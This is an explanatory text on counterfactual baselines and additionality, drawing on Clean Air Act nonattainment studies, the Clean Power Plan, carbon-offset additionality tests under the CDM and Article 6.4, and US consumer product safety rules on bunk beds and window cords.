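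The second step assumes that, without the rule, the designated counties would have changed by the same amount as the others. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. In the example, the designated counties' air would have gone from 20 to 19. That 19 is a baseline, even though the analyst calculated it from data.

The assumption can easily fail when the rule targets the dirtiest places. Suppose newer engines and boilers cut pollution by 10% everywhere. Pollution in the clean counties falls from 10 to 9, and in the dirty ones it would have fallen from 20 to 18 without the rule, so the true effect is 3. If dirty counties tend to improve faster in percentage terms, and their pollution would have fallen by 20%, to 16, the effect is only 1. The readings in the table fit all three cases.

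Researchers can check whether the two groups were already on different paths before the rule. If so, the groups would probably have stayed on different paths without it. Researchers can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation as if the rule had applied to places it never covered. A sizeable "effect" in those places means that the method is picking up something other than the rule.

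Spillovers also make the estimate too small if cleaner air drifts into neighbouring counties and too large if factories move there to escape the rule.

### Sulphur dioxide and a designation without much force

Average concentrations of sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, fell by about 80% in the US between 1970 and the late 1990s. In *Did the Clean Air Act Cause the Remarkable Decline in Sulfur Dioxide*, Greenstone (2003) asked how much of the fall came from nonattainment designations. He collected county designations from the Code of Federal Regulations and compared counties over 1975–80, 1981–86 and 1987–92.

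He had hoped to compare counties just above and just below the limit, but found that EPA was not following its own threshold. Of the 18 counties in his sample that were in nonattainment in 1978, only seven had exceeded the limit the year before. The same was true of only one of 23 in 1984 and one of 19 in 1990. Twelve of those 19 had not exceeded the limit in any of the previous ten years.

In the first period, sulphur dioxide fell by 0.0048 parts per million more in the designated counties than in the others by 1980, about 17% of the designated counties' starting level. But the designated counties started with about twice the concentration, and their air was already improving while air in the others was not. Once Greenstone adjusted for past pollution, the effect disappeared. He also matched designated counties with others that had a similar estimated chance of designation, given their pollution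 and economy. Those estimates suggested a reduction by 1980, but he could not distinguish them from zero, and he found matches for at most 11 of the 18 designated counties. For 1987–92, his regressions gave a reduction of 7–11%, and matching gave about half that. He concluded that the designations played a minor role in the national decline.

Greenstone's explanation for the strange list of counties also helps explain the small effect. EPA staff told him that a state must apply to have a designation lifted, and that this often requires an expensive computer model of the county's air, which some states could not afford. The staff were also willing to ease their oversight of counties that already met the limit. Many counties may therefore have kept the designation long after EPA stopped demanding much of them. Greenstone could not test this account.

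The result is narrower than the national 80% figure implies. Thirteen of the 19 counties designated in 1990 had been on the list every year since 1978, so their "before" years were also under the rule. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of additional years of designation, and might miss a large gain in the first few. Greenstone wrote that the source of the decline "remains a mystery", and thought the most likely causes were state and local rules or other parts of the Act, which also applied to the comparison counties. In the ten counties with monitors from 1969 to 1971, large falls began before regulators had implemented the 1970 law, though that is too few counties to generalise from.

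### Averages and the dirtiest monitors

A county average can hide an effect concentrated in one part of the county. Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009), in *Measuring the effects of the Clean Air Act Amendments on ambient PM10*, studied concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, from 1990 to 2005. After allowing for weather and local economic conditions, they found that nonattainment designation had no effect on concentrations at the average monitor in a designated county. At monitors that exceeded the annual limit, however, concentrations fell by 7–9 µg/m³, or 11–14%.

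A state has a good reason to concentrate on those monitors, because the highest reading keeps the area in nonattainment. If a county has ten monitors and the state cleans up the streets and factories around the worst one, lowering its reading by 8, the county average falls by only 0.8. Ordinary changes in the weather could easily hide a drop that small from a researcher. Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2011), in *The City-Level Effects of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, found a similar pattern in California. County designations did not explain the fall in particles there in the 1990s, but city-level designations accounted for a 6% reduction.

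The monitors with the highest readings are also the most likely to show a false effect. A monitor may exceed the limit because of a nearby building site or an unusually still winter, and its next readings will probably be lower whatever the government does. Auffhammer and colleagues allowed for weather and gave each monitor its own trend, which partly solves the problem, but a trend can't fully account for a single bad year.

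### Fine particles: one rule and two answers

The effects of the 2005 designations are easier to isolate, because EPA mostly followed its threshold and satellite data now cover the places without monitors. *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (Currie, Voorheis and Walker, working paper 2020, published 2023) combined satellite-based estimates of PM2.5 with census records of where people lived. It compared 62 designated commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market, with the rest of the country.

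Before 2005, the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, PM2.5 fell by 1.23 µg/m³ more in the designated zones, a difference of about 8%. The effect shrank by almost half when the researchers compared places only within the same state and year, which removes the influence of anything that affected a whole state. They considered the smaller figure more reliable.

They mainly studied the gap in exposure between Black and White Americans, which narrowed from about 1.6 µg/m³ in 2000 to 0.54 in 2015. They attributed over 60% of the narrowing to the 2005 rule and only about 13% to moves between neighbourhoods. Black Americans were more likely to live in the dirtiest areas, which were the ones EPA designated.

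Sager and Singer examined the same rule and disputed the comparison. Across about 72,000 census tracts, areas of a few thousand people each, they found that dirtier places had been cleaning up faster than clean ones before 2005, in percentage terms as well as in micrograms. They then ran a placebo test on areas that EPA had never designated, treating the dirtier half as if it had been. Under simple difference-in-differences, this fictitious designation appeared to reduce pollution.

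They tried three ways around the problem. The first keeps every tract but allows for faster improvement in dirtier ones. The second compares each designated tract with an undesignated one that began with similar pollution. Such pairs exist because EPA designated whole regions, including clean neighbourhoods, and because the sparse network of monitors missed some dirty places. The third uses only areas close to the limit of 15.

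| Method | Estimated effect of the 2005 designations (µg/m³) | "Effect" of the imaginary rule (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference-in-differences | −1.47 | −0.32 |
| Adjusted for starting pollution | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| Matched on starting pollution | −0.41 | −0.06 |
| Areas close to the limit | −0.36 | −0.11 |

The placebo effects in the last three rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The real effect in the last row is too, because few areas are close to the limit, and a variant of that method gave an estimate close to zero. Sager and Singer preferred the matched estimate, about 0.4 µg/m³ or 3% of the starting level, and kept it as their headline result in the final 2025 article.

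Currie and colleagues saw parallel trends where Sager and Singer saw diverging ones, largely because the two teams sorted counties differently. Of the 208 designated counties, 71 were already in nonattainment under the older standard for coarser particles. Currie and colleagues put such areas in the comparison group, since the new rule did not move them from unregulated to regulated. These areas were dirty and improving quickly, so including them made the comparison group's trend look more like the designated group's. This choice assumes that a second designation has no effect beyond the first, but Sager and Singer found that it had a larger effect in these areas than elsewhere. When they used Currie and colleagues' method, they reproduced the earlier result almost exactly, attributing 61.1% of the narrowing in the racial gap to the rule. After they adjusted for starting pollution, that share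 fell to 18.6%.

The 0.4 estimate is uncertain. Matching drops the most polluted tracts, where the rule seems to have worked best, because no undesignated tract resembles them. In the matched estimates, the improvement was about 0.1 µg/m³ in relatively clean tracts and 1.3 in the dirtiest tenth. When Sager and Singer let the effect grow with starting pollution, the average rose to 0.55 with matching and to 1.06 with the method that keeps every tract. Their estimates of the rule's share of the narrowing in the racial gap over ten years also vary widely, from 9% to 49%. There is good evidence that simple difference-in-differences overstated the effect, but weaker evidence that it did so threefold.

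A smaller effect on pollution need not mean a smaller benefit. Sager and Singer estimate that designation raised house prices by about 6%, a figure that varied little between methods. This implies that buyers paid a modest amount per microgram if the air improved by 1.5 µg/m³, and far more if it improved by only 0.4. The reasoning assumes that designation affected prices only through the air, which would be false if the rule also reduced local employment.

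The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Greenstone measured the effect of additional years under a nonattainment designation that had lost much of its effect, Auffhammer and colleagues measured pollution in the places regulators were watching, and the two PM2.5 studies differed mainly in which counties they compared. National average PM2.5 fell from 12 to 9 µg/m³ over the decade to 2011–13, and most of that fall would have happened without the 2005 designations. Some of it came from other federal rules, such as those on vehicle exhaust, so it can be credited to the Clean Air Act but not to the designations.

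### The Clean Power Plan

Economists studying a past rule can use records of what happened, but an agency deciding whether to adopt one has only forecasts. In August 2015 EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which set each state a goal for the carbon dioxide from its power plants. States could meet their goals by making coal plants more efficient or by shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. EPA expected the sector's emissions in 2030 to be 32% below their 2005 level with the plan and about 17% below without it.

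States would have had to start complying in 2022, but the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016 while lawsuits continued, and it never took effect. By 2019 the sector's emissions were about a third below their 2005 level anyway, passing the target eleven years early.

The largest cause was cheap natural gas, which displaced coal. Wind and solar power also became cheaper, and electricity demand barely grew. Policy contributed too. Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar in December 2015, four months after EPA finished its forecast, and many states required utilities to buy renewable power. This section uses "the market" as shorthand for all of these causes, including policy.

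The stay made it possible to observe something close to the counterfactual, which is rare. If the Court had let the plan go ahead, emissions would have fallen below the target, and an evaluator using the 2015 baseline would have credited the plan with a cut of about 15 percentage points that would have happened without it.

EPA's estimates of what repeal would do changed with the baseline. When the Trump administration proposed repeal in October 2017, the agency largely reused the 2015 modelling and said that repeal could avoid up to $33 billion in costs in 2030. In August 2018 it proposed a weaker replacement and estimated that this could lead to as many as 1,400 more premature deaths a year by 2030 than under the plan. In its final analysis in June 2019, it concluded that repeal would most likely change neither emissions nor costs. If the plan no longer required anything of the industry,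 repealing it would neither save money nor cause harm, so the agency based the repeal on its view that the Act had never authorised the plan.

A baseline fixed in 2015 was always likely to be wrong by 2030, because it depended on fifteen years of gas prices, technology and legislation. EPA could reasonably have expected to miss, and the remedy is partly to update the forecast before acting on it, as the agency eventually did. It also helps to forecast several futures, because a limit on emissions matters only in those where emissions would otherwise exceed it:

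effect of a limit = emissions without it − the limit, or zero if emissions would be lower anyway

Suppose a rule limits emissions to 68, on a scale where 2005 emissions are 100. Without the rule, there is a three-in-four chance that emissions will fall to 60, and a one-in-four chance that gas will become expensive, coal will recover and emissions will reach 80. The average forecast is 65, so an analyst who uses it as the only baseline would conclude that the rule does nothing. But if emissions would otherwise reach 80, the rule cuts them by 12, so its expected effect is a cut of 3. Because the rule insures against high emissions, one year of low emissions does not show that it was worthless.

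Supporters of the plan made a version of this argument, that a legal limit would stop emissions from rebounding. They also pointed out that some states were behind on their own goals, which a national total does not show. That reply has some merit, but the plan allowed trading, so one state's surplus could have covered another's shortfall. The number of lagging states forced to act would have depended on how widely states chose to trade.

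Others argued that because the industry had reached the target early without being required to, the target was too weak, and EPA should have tightened the plan instead of repealing it. Justice Elena Kagan made a related point in her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that the Act did not allow EPA to set limits based on shifting generation between fuels. She wrote that market forces alone had met the plan's national target, through the very shifts the plan envisioned, and that this proved how moderate the plan was. Her argument counters the charge that the plan was a drastic intervention, but it also implies that the plan as written would have added little. The case for a stricter rule would need its own baseline.

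Anticipation of the plan may account for some of the reduction. EPA had published a draft in 2014, and even after the Court suspended the plan, a power company planning a plant that would run for forty years had reason to expect some limit on carbon. But coal plants kept closing after the suspension and after EPA repealed the plan. If the plan had been the main reason for the closures, they should have slowed.

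## Carbon offsets: testing whether a project would have happened anyway

Unlike EPA's mistaken forecast for the Clean Power Plan, a mistaken baseline in a carbon offset scheme itself adds carbon dioxide to the air, because another polluter uses the resulting credits to emit more.

### What a credit allows

An offset credit certifies that a project has kept one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, out of the atmosphere. A buyer whose emissions are limited can hand in the credit and emit one tonne above its limit. The largest scheme of this kind was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments created under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Projects in developing countries earned the credits, and industrialised countries and companies in the European Union's carbon market used them.

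Suppose a German power company with a limit of 100 tonnes buys 10 credits from an Indian wind farm and emits 110 tonnes. If the farm exists only because of the credits, and its electricity replaces coal power that would have released 10 tonnes, global emissions are the same as if the company had kept to its limit. The reduction has simply taken place where it was cheaper. If the investor would have built the farm anyway, the Indian reduction would have happened with or without the credits, and the company's extra 10 tonnes are a net addition:

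increase in global emissions = credits used − reductions that the credits caused

This makes deadweight more harmful in an offset scheme than in a subsidy. A government that subsidises a wind farm that would have been built anyway wastes its money, but the subsidy does not raise emissions.

### The additionality tool

In 2004, the CDM's Executive Board, which ran the scheme, adopted a standard procedure for testing additionality. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) publishes the 2012 version as the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) and still listed it as active in February 2026. The project's developer works through the steps, and an auditor accredited under the scheme checks the evidence. A developer who can show that a project is the first of its kind may skip the remaining steps.

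All other developers begin by listing the realistic ways to provide the same output or service, which must include the project itself without credits. For example, a landfill gives off methane as its waste rots, and the operator could let the gas escape, burn it in a flare, or burn it to generate electricity. The developer then rules out any alternative that would break a binding law.

In the second step, an investment analysis, the developer has to show that without income from credits, the project is either a worse investment than one of the alternatives or not worth making. A project with no other income, such as a flare, passes if some alternative costs less. For a project that does earn money, the developer usually calculates the internal rate of return, the yearly percentage earned on the money invested, and compares it with the return on an alternative or with a benchmark. The benchmark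 may be based on government bond rates plus a premium for risk, or on the return that lenders and investors demand for comparable projects.

A hypothetical wind farm costs $100 million and earns $12.5 million a year indefinitely, a return of 12.5%. If investors in that country want 12%, someone will build it without credits. But if the developer puts the cost at $105 million, the return falls to 11.9% and the farm appears to need them. The tool guards against this by requiring a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes in the assumptions. If the auditor tests a cost 10% lower, the developer has to claim about $116 million to keep the return below 12%, which is harder to defend. The same check can also reject honest developers' projects. A farm that costs $100 million and earns $11.5 million a year returns only 11.5%, but it fails the test because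 its return would be 12.8% at a cost of $90 million.

Instead of an investment analysis, or alongside it, developers may use a barrier analysis. This means showing that something other than a poor return stands in the way of the project, such as investors' reluctance to put money into the country, a shortage of trained workers or a technology that may not work locally. The credits must help overcome the barrier, and at least one alternative to the project must not face it. A project that fails the investment analysis can still qualify this way. Most large projects face some barrier, so developers can easily find one, but it is hard to prove that the prospect of credits overcame it.

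### The common practice test

The last step is a check on the others. If many companies have already built similar projects without credits, a developer's claim to need them is less believable. UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015) turns this idea into a formula for the main types of project. The developer counts plants in the host country that apply the same kind of measure, use the same energy source where the project involves a switch of technology, and have between 50% and 150% of the project's capacity. They must have started operating before the project did. The developer leaves out any plant that already belongs to the CDM or is applying to join, and calls the number that remain N_all. N_diff is the number of these that use a different technology. Then:

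F = 1 − N_diff / N_all

The project is common practice, and so not additional, if F is greater than 0.2 and N_all − N_diff is greater than 3.

Suppose a developer proposes a 40-megawatt wind farm in a country with 30 farms of between 20 and 60 megawatts. Eighteen are in the CDM or applying to join it, which leaves an N_all of 12. A plant's technology counts as different if the plant had access to different subsidies when its owner decided to invest, or if its cost per unit of capacity differs by at least 20%. Owners of eight of the 12 farms invested when they could get a tax break that has since ended, so N_diff is 8. F is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, and four similar farms remain. Both figures exceed their thresholds, so the project fails the test.

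| Case | N_all | N_diff | F | N_all − N_diff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 8 | 0.33 | 4 | Common practice |
| One more farm counts as different | 12 | 9 | 0.25 | 3 | Passes |
| Two of the four similar farms apply for credits | 10 | 8 | 0.20 | 2 | Passes |
| A much larger market | 300 | 250 | 0.17 | 50 | Passes |

The result in the second row depends on whether a single farm's construction cost differs from the new farm's by 19% or 21%. The result in the third depends on whether other developers have applied for credits. Excluding farms that have applied is reasonable, because otherwise the scheme's own success would disqualify later projects. But it assumes that nobody would have built those farms without credits, which is the point in doubt. If all 30 owners applied, the developer would have no farms left to count and the project would pass.

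In the last row, companies have built 50 similar farms with no help, and the next one still qualifies. The formula measures how common a practice is, but the counterfactual question is whether one project would have been built anyway, and that project may be on a better or worse site than the others. The Executive Board knew that the thresholds could err in both directions. In a concept note prepared under its 2020–21 work plan, UNFCCC staff had to address both false positives (projects that pass but should not) and false negatives (projects that fail but should pass).

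### Activities that the law already requires

The first step of the tool contains a rule that private schemes call regulatory surplus. Under this rule, an activity required by law cannot earn credits, because the law would have brought it about anyway. Verra, which runs a large private crediting programme, applies it to every project in addition to its other tests. Plan Vivo's *Tool for Demonstrating Additionality* also excludes activities that people carry out to meet industry standards.

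In a regulatory surplus test, the analyst takes the law as the baseline and asks what the project adds to it. This reverses the question of whether a law adds to voluntary practice. The two questions are similar enough in form that *Determining Additionality of a Policy*, a pilot tool from Gold Standard, another private certifier, applies barrier and common practice analyses to policies so that the policies' results can earn certification.

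A law counts in the CDM's baseline only if people obey it. The UNFCCC lets a developer keep an unlawful alternative under consideration by showing that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law and that violations are widespread. A landfill operator could therefore earn credits for capturing methane in a country where a law requires it but almost nobody complies. This baseline describes the counterfactual correctly, because a law that everyone ignores would not have stopped the methane.

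Regulatory surplus can discourage governments from passing climate laws. Suppose 20 of a country's 100 landfills capture methane and each earns $1 million a year from foreign buyers of credits. A law requiring capture everywhere would clean up the other 80 but end $20 million a year in foreign income, so the government may decide to wait. It has a similar reason not to subsidise wind power, because a farm that is profitable with the subsidy no longer needs credits. A rule that helps ensure each credit represents an additional reduction can therefore delay a policy that would cut emissions by more than the credits do.

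The Executive Board responded with a rule on national policies, issued in 2004 and revised in 2005. Developers could leave out of the baseline any policy favouring cleaner technology that a government had adopted after November 2001, so wind farms would not lose their credits because their government had introduced a wind subsidy. Developers also had to leave out policies favouring dirtier technology if they dated from after the Kyoto Protocol, so that a country could not inflate its baseline by subsidising coal.

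The remedy fits subsidies better than bans, because the tool still requires every alternative to comply with binding laws that people generally obey. The exception for unenforced laws means a government risks losing fewer credits by passing a law, but gives it a reason not to enforce that law. When developers ignore a subsidy, the baseline no longer reflects what would have happened. A wind farm that an investor would have built for the subsidy can appear unprofitable and earn credits, so emissions rise elsewhere. The Board accepted some false credits to avoid discouraging good policy. Suspicion remained that governments were adjusting policy to suit the test. In 2009 the Board rejected several Chinese wind farms after questioning whether the authorities had lowered the price paid for their electricity to make them look dependent on credits.

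### How often projects passed wrongly

Three studies have estimated how many credits stood for real reductions, each by a different method.

In *How additional is the CDM?*, a report for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan, Füssler and colleagues (2016) examined the rules behind each test and how developers had applied them, then assessed the scheme's main types of project. They judged that 85% of the projects they covered, with 73% of the credits the scheme could supply between 2013 and 2020, had a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were both additional and not overestimated. Only 2% of projects, with 7% of the credits, had a high likelihood. Wind and hydroelectric projects did badly because credits added little to their income from selling electricity. Projects that destroyed industrial gases did better because owners usually have no reason to pay for that except the credits.

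These percentages are judgements about types of project. The researchers did not observe which individual projects would have gone ahead without credits, so a wind farm on a poor site counts among the doubtful 85% even if it could not have been built without credits.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2021) uses data on the locations and characteristics of 1,350 Indian wind farms, some with credits and some without. It compares pairs in which the farm without credits was the less promising one. If an investor built a farm on a worse site without credits, the better farm would very likely have been built without them too. By this reasoning, at least 52% of the credits that the CDM approved for Indian wind farms went to projects that did not need them.

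The method improves on the common practice test. Both use unsupported projects as evidence, but the CDM formula only counts them, whereas the researchers compared how attractive they were. Their figure is a minimum because a supported farm with no weaker unsupported counterpart may also have been viable. It could still be too high if the unsupported farms had advantages missing from the data, such as cheap land or a lender who trusted the owner. But that would have to be true of a great many pairs to reverse the finding, and it is hard to see why owners with such advantages would so often turn down free income from credits.

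Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar activities that had not earned credits. All the studies used experiments or careful comparison groups. The credited projects came from private programmes as well as the CDM and accounted for about a fifth of all credits issued, or nearly a billion tonnes. Less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions.

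| Type of project | Share of credits backed by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

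The 16% reflects two kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure how often additionality tests gave the right answer. A project may have been going ahead anyway, or it may be additional but earn more credits than the tonnes it saves. The second problem is severe for cookstove projects, because developers have tended to overestimate how much wood each household saves and how consistently it uses the new stove. The first matters more for wind farms, whose electricity output is metered. A finding of no significant reduction from wind is compatible with the Indian study, whose 52% was a minimum estimate of the waste. The 16% average also depends on which projects researchers chose to study, and the fifth of the market they covered may not be typical of the rest.

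### Why applicants could pass

Under the original 2004 tool, UNFCCC required developers of projects already under way to show from their own documents that they had seriously considered the CDM when they decided to proceed. The Board removed this test of intentions from the tool in 2007, but a requirement to show prior consideration remained elsewhere in the scheme's rules.

A developer who would have built a wind farm regardless can pass such a test without lying, because any competent company will consider an extra source of income and its board minutes will show that it did. The minutes are poor evidence of whether the income decided the matter, because the people who write them know that an auditor may one day read them. The investment analysis is also weak evidence, because the auditor relies on figures from the developer, who knows the real cost of turbines, the loan terms and the lowest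 return the company would accept. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Nobody in the transaction gains by finding fault, since the buyer wants cheap credits and the host country wants the investment.

The mix of applicants also affects how many approved projects are additional. A project that would go ahead anyway already has its finance and permits, so it can easily apply for credits, while one that depends on credits has to find investors willing to bet on their price. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants would have gone ahead anyway, and that the test catches 40% of them while wrongly rejecting 20% of the other 300. It approves 420 non-additional projects and 240 additional ones, so 64% of those approved would have happened anyway. Making the test stricter may not help much if the projects that don't need credits also have the best paperwork.

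Evidence is more useful when the applicant does not control it. The Indian study used evidence of what other investors had built, and the studies of clean air rules by Currie and colleagues and by Sager and Singer used satellite data.

### The Paris Agreement's new standard

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a successor to the CDM, and its Supervisory Body adopted an additionality standard, *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, in February 2025. A revised version has applied since 21 May 2026. The standard binds those who write methodologies, the detailed rules for each type of project, which determine what developers have to prove.

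Under the new standard, a project must go beyond what the law requires, must be one that would not have happened without the mechanism, and must not lock in polluting technology. The last condition is not a counterfactual test, since a more efficient coal plant might depend entirely on credits and still fail because it would keep burning coal for decades.

The legal test is wider than the CDM's. It covers statutes, court orders, permits and agreements companies make to avoid being taken to court. It also covers support schemes with a fixed target, if the target would produce the same reduction without the project. For example, if a government holds auctions until it has 5,000 megawatts of wind power, a farm that wins a contract takes a place that another farm would have filled, so credits for it would add nothing to the total.

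Analysts must now account for all relevant national policies, including subsidies, instead of imagining a world without the newer ones. This makes the baseline more realistic but again gives governments a reason not to legislate. The standard partly remedies this with an exception for laws that refer to the mechanism or include it as a means of carrying them out. For example, a government could require landfills to capture methane and let operators finance the work with credits under the same law. The exception removes the penalty for legislating, but only by allowing credits for something the law requires. These credits are additional only if operators would not have obeyed the law without them. The reason not to legislate is also weaker because developers may not have to repeat the legal analysis until they renew the crediting period, the years for which a project can earn credits, so a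 new law need not end their income at once.

The standard also limits the developer's choice of test. Investment analysis is the default, and its figures must match what the developer showed its own management and lenders when the project started. A developer can still distort the figures, but it would have to mislead its bank as well as the auditor. Barrier analysis is mainly for households and for small organisations that cannot usually borrow, and anecdotal evidence no longer counts. Both analyses also require a common practice test. Developers of standardised products such as electricity may instead have to beat a performance threshold, which the methodology's writers must set so that a project that passes has at least a 90% chance of being additional. That figure is demanding given the findings on Indian wind farms, and proving that a threshold meets it would require the kind of evidence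 the CDM never collected.

The standard requires each methodology to set its own conservative threshold for common practice, based on how far a technology has spread relative to its realistic maximum market. The CDM used a single threshold of one in five. A draft of the accompanying tool, UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis*, offered a choice between counting comparable projects, with at least three required, and measuring market penetration. The minimum covers cases where every comparable project has applied for credits, leaving none to compare.

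The Article 6.4 Supervisory Body adopted its first methodology, on landfill gas, in October 2025, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of the 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2025). UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) reports that the body adopted a methodology for renewable electricity in July 2026 and immediately asked its experts to keep the common practice thresholds under review. At the same meeting it sent back a draft on cookstoves, partly because of a threshold set at 4.5% of target households already owning an equally efficient stove. Members asked whether the draft accounted for adoption speeding up without the scheme. If 4% of households own such a stove and the share doubles every year, 32% will own one after three years, so a project that is additional when it begins can soon stop being additional. In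 October, UA.News' *UN introduces carbon credit reserve for clean cookstove projects*, citing Climate Home News, reported that the body had approved two cookstove methodologies. A further UNFCCC draft of the additionality standard would extend it from single projects to programmes made up of many small ones.

The first credits under Article 6.4 went to a cookstove programme in Myanmar in February 2026, before either cookstove methodology existed, so they do not test the new rules. On 6 October at least 130 civil society groups asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits, according to Down To Earth's *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (2026). The groups cited analyses estimating that the programme had received 14 times too many credits under the CDM and would receive seven times too many under Article 6.4. Those estimates concern how much wood each stove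 saves, which even a strict additionality test does not measure.

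## Products, appliances and video games: when voluntary conduct can block a rule

A carbon project can fail an additionality test if too many companies already do the same thing without credits. US product safety law applies a similar test to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household goods. The CPSC may not impose a safety standard if a voluntary one already does enough. Judges have considered related questions in cases about appliances, video games and cigarette packets, and the outcomes have depended heavily on who had to prove that voluntary conduct was inadequate.

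### The two-part test

Congress created the Commission in 1972 and added the preference for voluntary standards in 1981. Trade associations and standards bodies write these standards, usually in committees that Commission staff can join. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if compliance would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and substantial compliance is likely.

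Before the Commission can issue a rule, it must find, based on substantial evidence, either that the voluntary standard is inadequate or that too few products are likely to follow it. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough.

Suppose a product would injure 100 children a year if nobody followed any standard. Suppose also that a mandatory rule would prevent 95% of injuries from products that comply, and that 98% of products would comply. The rule would then prevent about 93 injuries a year. The table shows what it would add to each of three invented voluntary standards.

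| Voluntary standard | Injuries prevented on complying products | Products that comply | Injuries prevented | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and widely followed | 95% | 95% | 90 | 3 |
| Weak and widely followed | 50% | 98% | 49 | 44 |
| Strict and often ignored | 95% | 60% | 57 | 36 |

The Act blocks the rule in the first row and allows it in the other two. This is a rough test of additionality, because the Commission looks at how much risk the voluntary standard leaves and does not directly consider how much of that risk a rule would remove. In the first row, the Commission could not issue a rule even if preventing the last three injuries cost almost nothing. In the third row, it could issue one even if the firms that ignore the voluntary standard would probably ignore a law too, although it would then struggle to show that the benefits justified the costs.

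When the Commission relies on a voluntary standard, it must monitor compliance, and manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report products that fail the standard. The baseline for a mandatory rule is therefore a voluntary standard with some legal backing.

Congress chose the opposite default for cribs, high chairs and other durable infant products. A 2008 law requires the Commission to make the voluntary standards mandatory or write stricter ones, regardless of how many manufacturers already comply.

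### Bunk beds: how much compliance is substantial

A small child can slip feet first through a gap in the guardrail of an upper bunk and hang by the head. A voluntary standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, limited the size of these gaps. When CPSC (1999) proposed a mandatory standard, it reported that it had recalled more than half a million beds in four years for not meeting the voluntary one.

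Recalls show that some manufacturers ignored the standard, but not what share of beds those manufacturers made. Staff estimated that about nine in ten new bunk beds conformed, but the Commission still found that compliance was not substantial. It counted complying products rather than complying firms, following the record of the 1981 debates in Congress, so that many tiny manufacturers could not outweigh one large one. It declined to set a single percentage as the threshold for all products and looked at the hazard instead. The victims were young children, the injury was often death, and a bed can stay in use for well over a decade, so even one nonconforming bed in ten put many children at risk.

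The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Panel OKs Mandatory Bunk Bed Safety Standards* reported that one commissioner, Mary Sheila Gall, objected that a mandatory standard was "not a magic wand" that would bring complete compliance. She was right, and the relevant comparison is between compliance under the rule and without it. The rule could raise compliance because small manufacturers who had never heard of the ASTM standard would be more likely to learn of a federal law, and because the Commission could penalise those who broke it. In the same article, an executive at Catalina Furniture, a large Californian maker of bunk beds, said that she saw noncompliant beds "everywhere" and that her own company would not have to change its designs. For a firm like hers, the mandate would mainly affect competitors.

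Compliance was not the Commission's only basis for the rule. The mandatory standard went further than the voluntary one, for example by requiring a continuous guardrail on the wall side of the top bunk, so it could change even beds that already met the voluntary standard.

The same test later weighed against further rules. Petitioners asked the Commission to address the risk of children being trapped at the side of a bunk bed or caught on its corner posts. In CPSC's *Petition for Change to Bunk Bed Standard*, staff recommended refusing both requests because ASTM had revised its standard to cover the two hazards and manufacturers were likely to follow it. The revision gave critics of the voluntary standard part of what they wanted but also removed the ground for a rule.

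### Window cords: two rules for one hazard

Children can strangle on the cords that raise and lower blinds and shades. According to Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the industry's trade association adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 and has since revised it seven times. The 2018 version required stock products, which factories make before anyone orders them, to have no cord, a cord that children could not reach, or a cord no longer than 8 inches. It still allowed long cords on custom products, which made up about 44% of units sold.

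In November 2022 the Commission responded with two rules. For stock products, CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022) declared a hazardous operating cord a "substantial product hazard". The Commission can add a product to this list only if a voluntary standard has been effective and products substantially comply with it. The same evidence of compliance that would block an ordinary safety standard is therefore required for a listing. A listing changes little for firms that already comply. Its main effect is to keep them complying, because a company that goes back to selling corded stock blinds has to report them to the Commission.

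For custom products, the Commission had to pass the two-part test. In CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022), it conceded that the products substantially complied with the 2018 standard, based partly on a statement from the trade association. Nobody who commented on the proposal disagreed. The case for the rule therefore depended entirely on showing that the standard was inadequate.

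Staff reviewed accident reports and found 209 strangulations and near misses among children aged eight or younger from 2009 to 2021, 100 of them fatal. They could identify the product as custom in 36 cases and as stock in 50. For each custom case, they asked which type of cord was involved and whether the stricter requirements for stock products would have removed it. They concluded that those requirements would have prevented all 31 custom cases involving operating cords.

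That result shows what a strict rule could prevent, but it gives little indication of how many injuries would still occur under the 2018 standard. Custom blinds last about ten years, so many of the blinds in the reports probably predated the standard. Staff identified only two custom cases from 2018 onwards, though they could not tell whether the product was stock or custom in 38 of the 41 cases from those years.

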